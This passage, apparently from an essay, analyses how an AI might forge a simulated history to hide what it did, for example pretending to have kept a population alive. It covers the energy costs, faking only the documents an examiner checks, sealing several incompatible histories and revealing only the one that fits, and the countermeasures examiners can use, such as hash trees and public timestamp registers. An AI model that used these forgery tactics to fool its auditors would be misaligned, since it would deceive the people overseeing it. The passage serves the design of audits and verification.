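At Landauer's limit, with one bit erased per operation, the simulation would take 7 × 10¹⁴ joules, which a large power station delivers in about eight days. A computer a million times less efficient would need roughly as much energy as humanity now uses in a year. An AI with the resources of a solar system could easily supply that energy, and could run the simulation much faster than real time. If the simulated people were conscious, running the simulation might give happy lives to the population the AI was pretending to have kept.

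An examiner cannot easily use logical depth to test for forgery. No general method can find the shortest program for a string, so nobody can be sure that a string has no quick explanation. A detailed simulation of events that never happened may also be as deep as a record of real events.

### Fitting the evidence that remains

A simulated history must also match evidence the forger cannot alter, such as light that has already left. A simulation that starts from an invented past will usually disagree with that evidence. If the evidence amounts to 100 bits, and the forger can only rerun the whole simulation until the result matches, about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts are needed. At the energy just given, they would take about 9 × 10⁴⁴ joules, the lifetime output of about eight Suns.

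A sensible forger would change facts about a history one at a time, since most can be changed separately. If the 100 bits were independent, this would take about 200 small attempts. Hash functions are hard to match because they are designed so that a file whose hash has 255 of 256 bits correct gives no help with the last bit, but natural evidence rarely has this property.

The forger can reduce the computation further by faking only what the examiner will check. If the examiner will read 500 documents from an archive of a trillion, and the forger knows which ones, it needs to write only those 500. It could even write each document when the examiner asks for it, as long as it keeps them all consistent.

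Examiners can make this much harder with a hash tree. They ask the AI for a single fingerprint of the whole archive first, and only then choose documents at random. The AI can no longer write them to order, because each must fit the fingerprint it has already given. If 1 per cent of the archive is missing or contradicts the rest, checking 500 documents exposes the problem with probability

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 per cent.

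This forces the AI to compute the entire archive in advance. That does not take much computation in absolute terms, since an AI that could simulate a thousand years of human life could also write a trillion documents. To expose the forgery, the examiner would have to find a contradiction among the documents, or between them and other evidence.

### Sealing a lie

A valid timestamp shows that a document existed in exactly its current form at the stated time, as Haber and Stornetta explain in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*. It is not evidence that the contents are true. If the Soviet commission had timestamped its report falsely blaming Germany for the Katyn massacre, the timestamp would still be valid today. Proof of work has the same limit, because the computers do the same work whatever the record contains.

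An actor can also seal several incompatible histories and later reveal only the one that fits what examiners have found. Examiners can't tell from one fingerprint how many others the actor has made. They could guard against this by accepting only seals from a public register that lists every fingerprint an actor submits, and by asking to see the file behind each one.

Once a forger seals a false record by publishing its fingerprint, the text can't be changed without detection, so examiners can test a fixed account against new evidence. If Soviet officials had already published a fingerprint of the Katyn report when journalists pointed out the victims' winter clothes, they could not have revised the text unnoticed. An AI that seals a false history early has to guess what evidence will turn up later. If it waits for that evidence, it has to explain why nobody sealed the records at the time.
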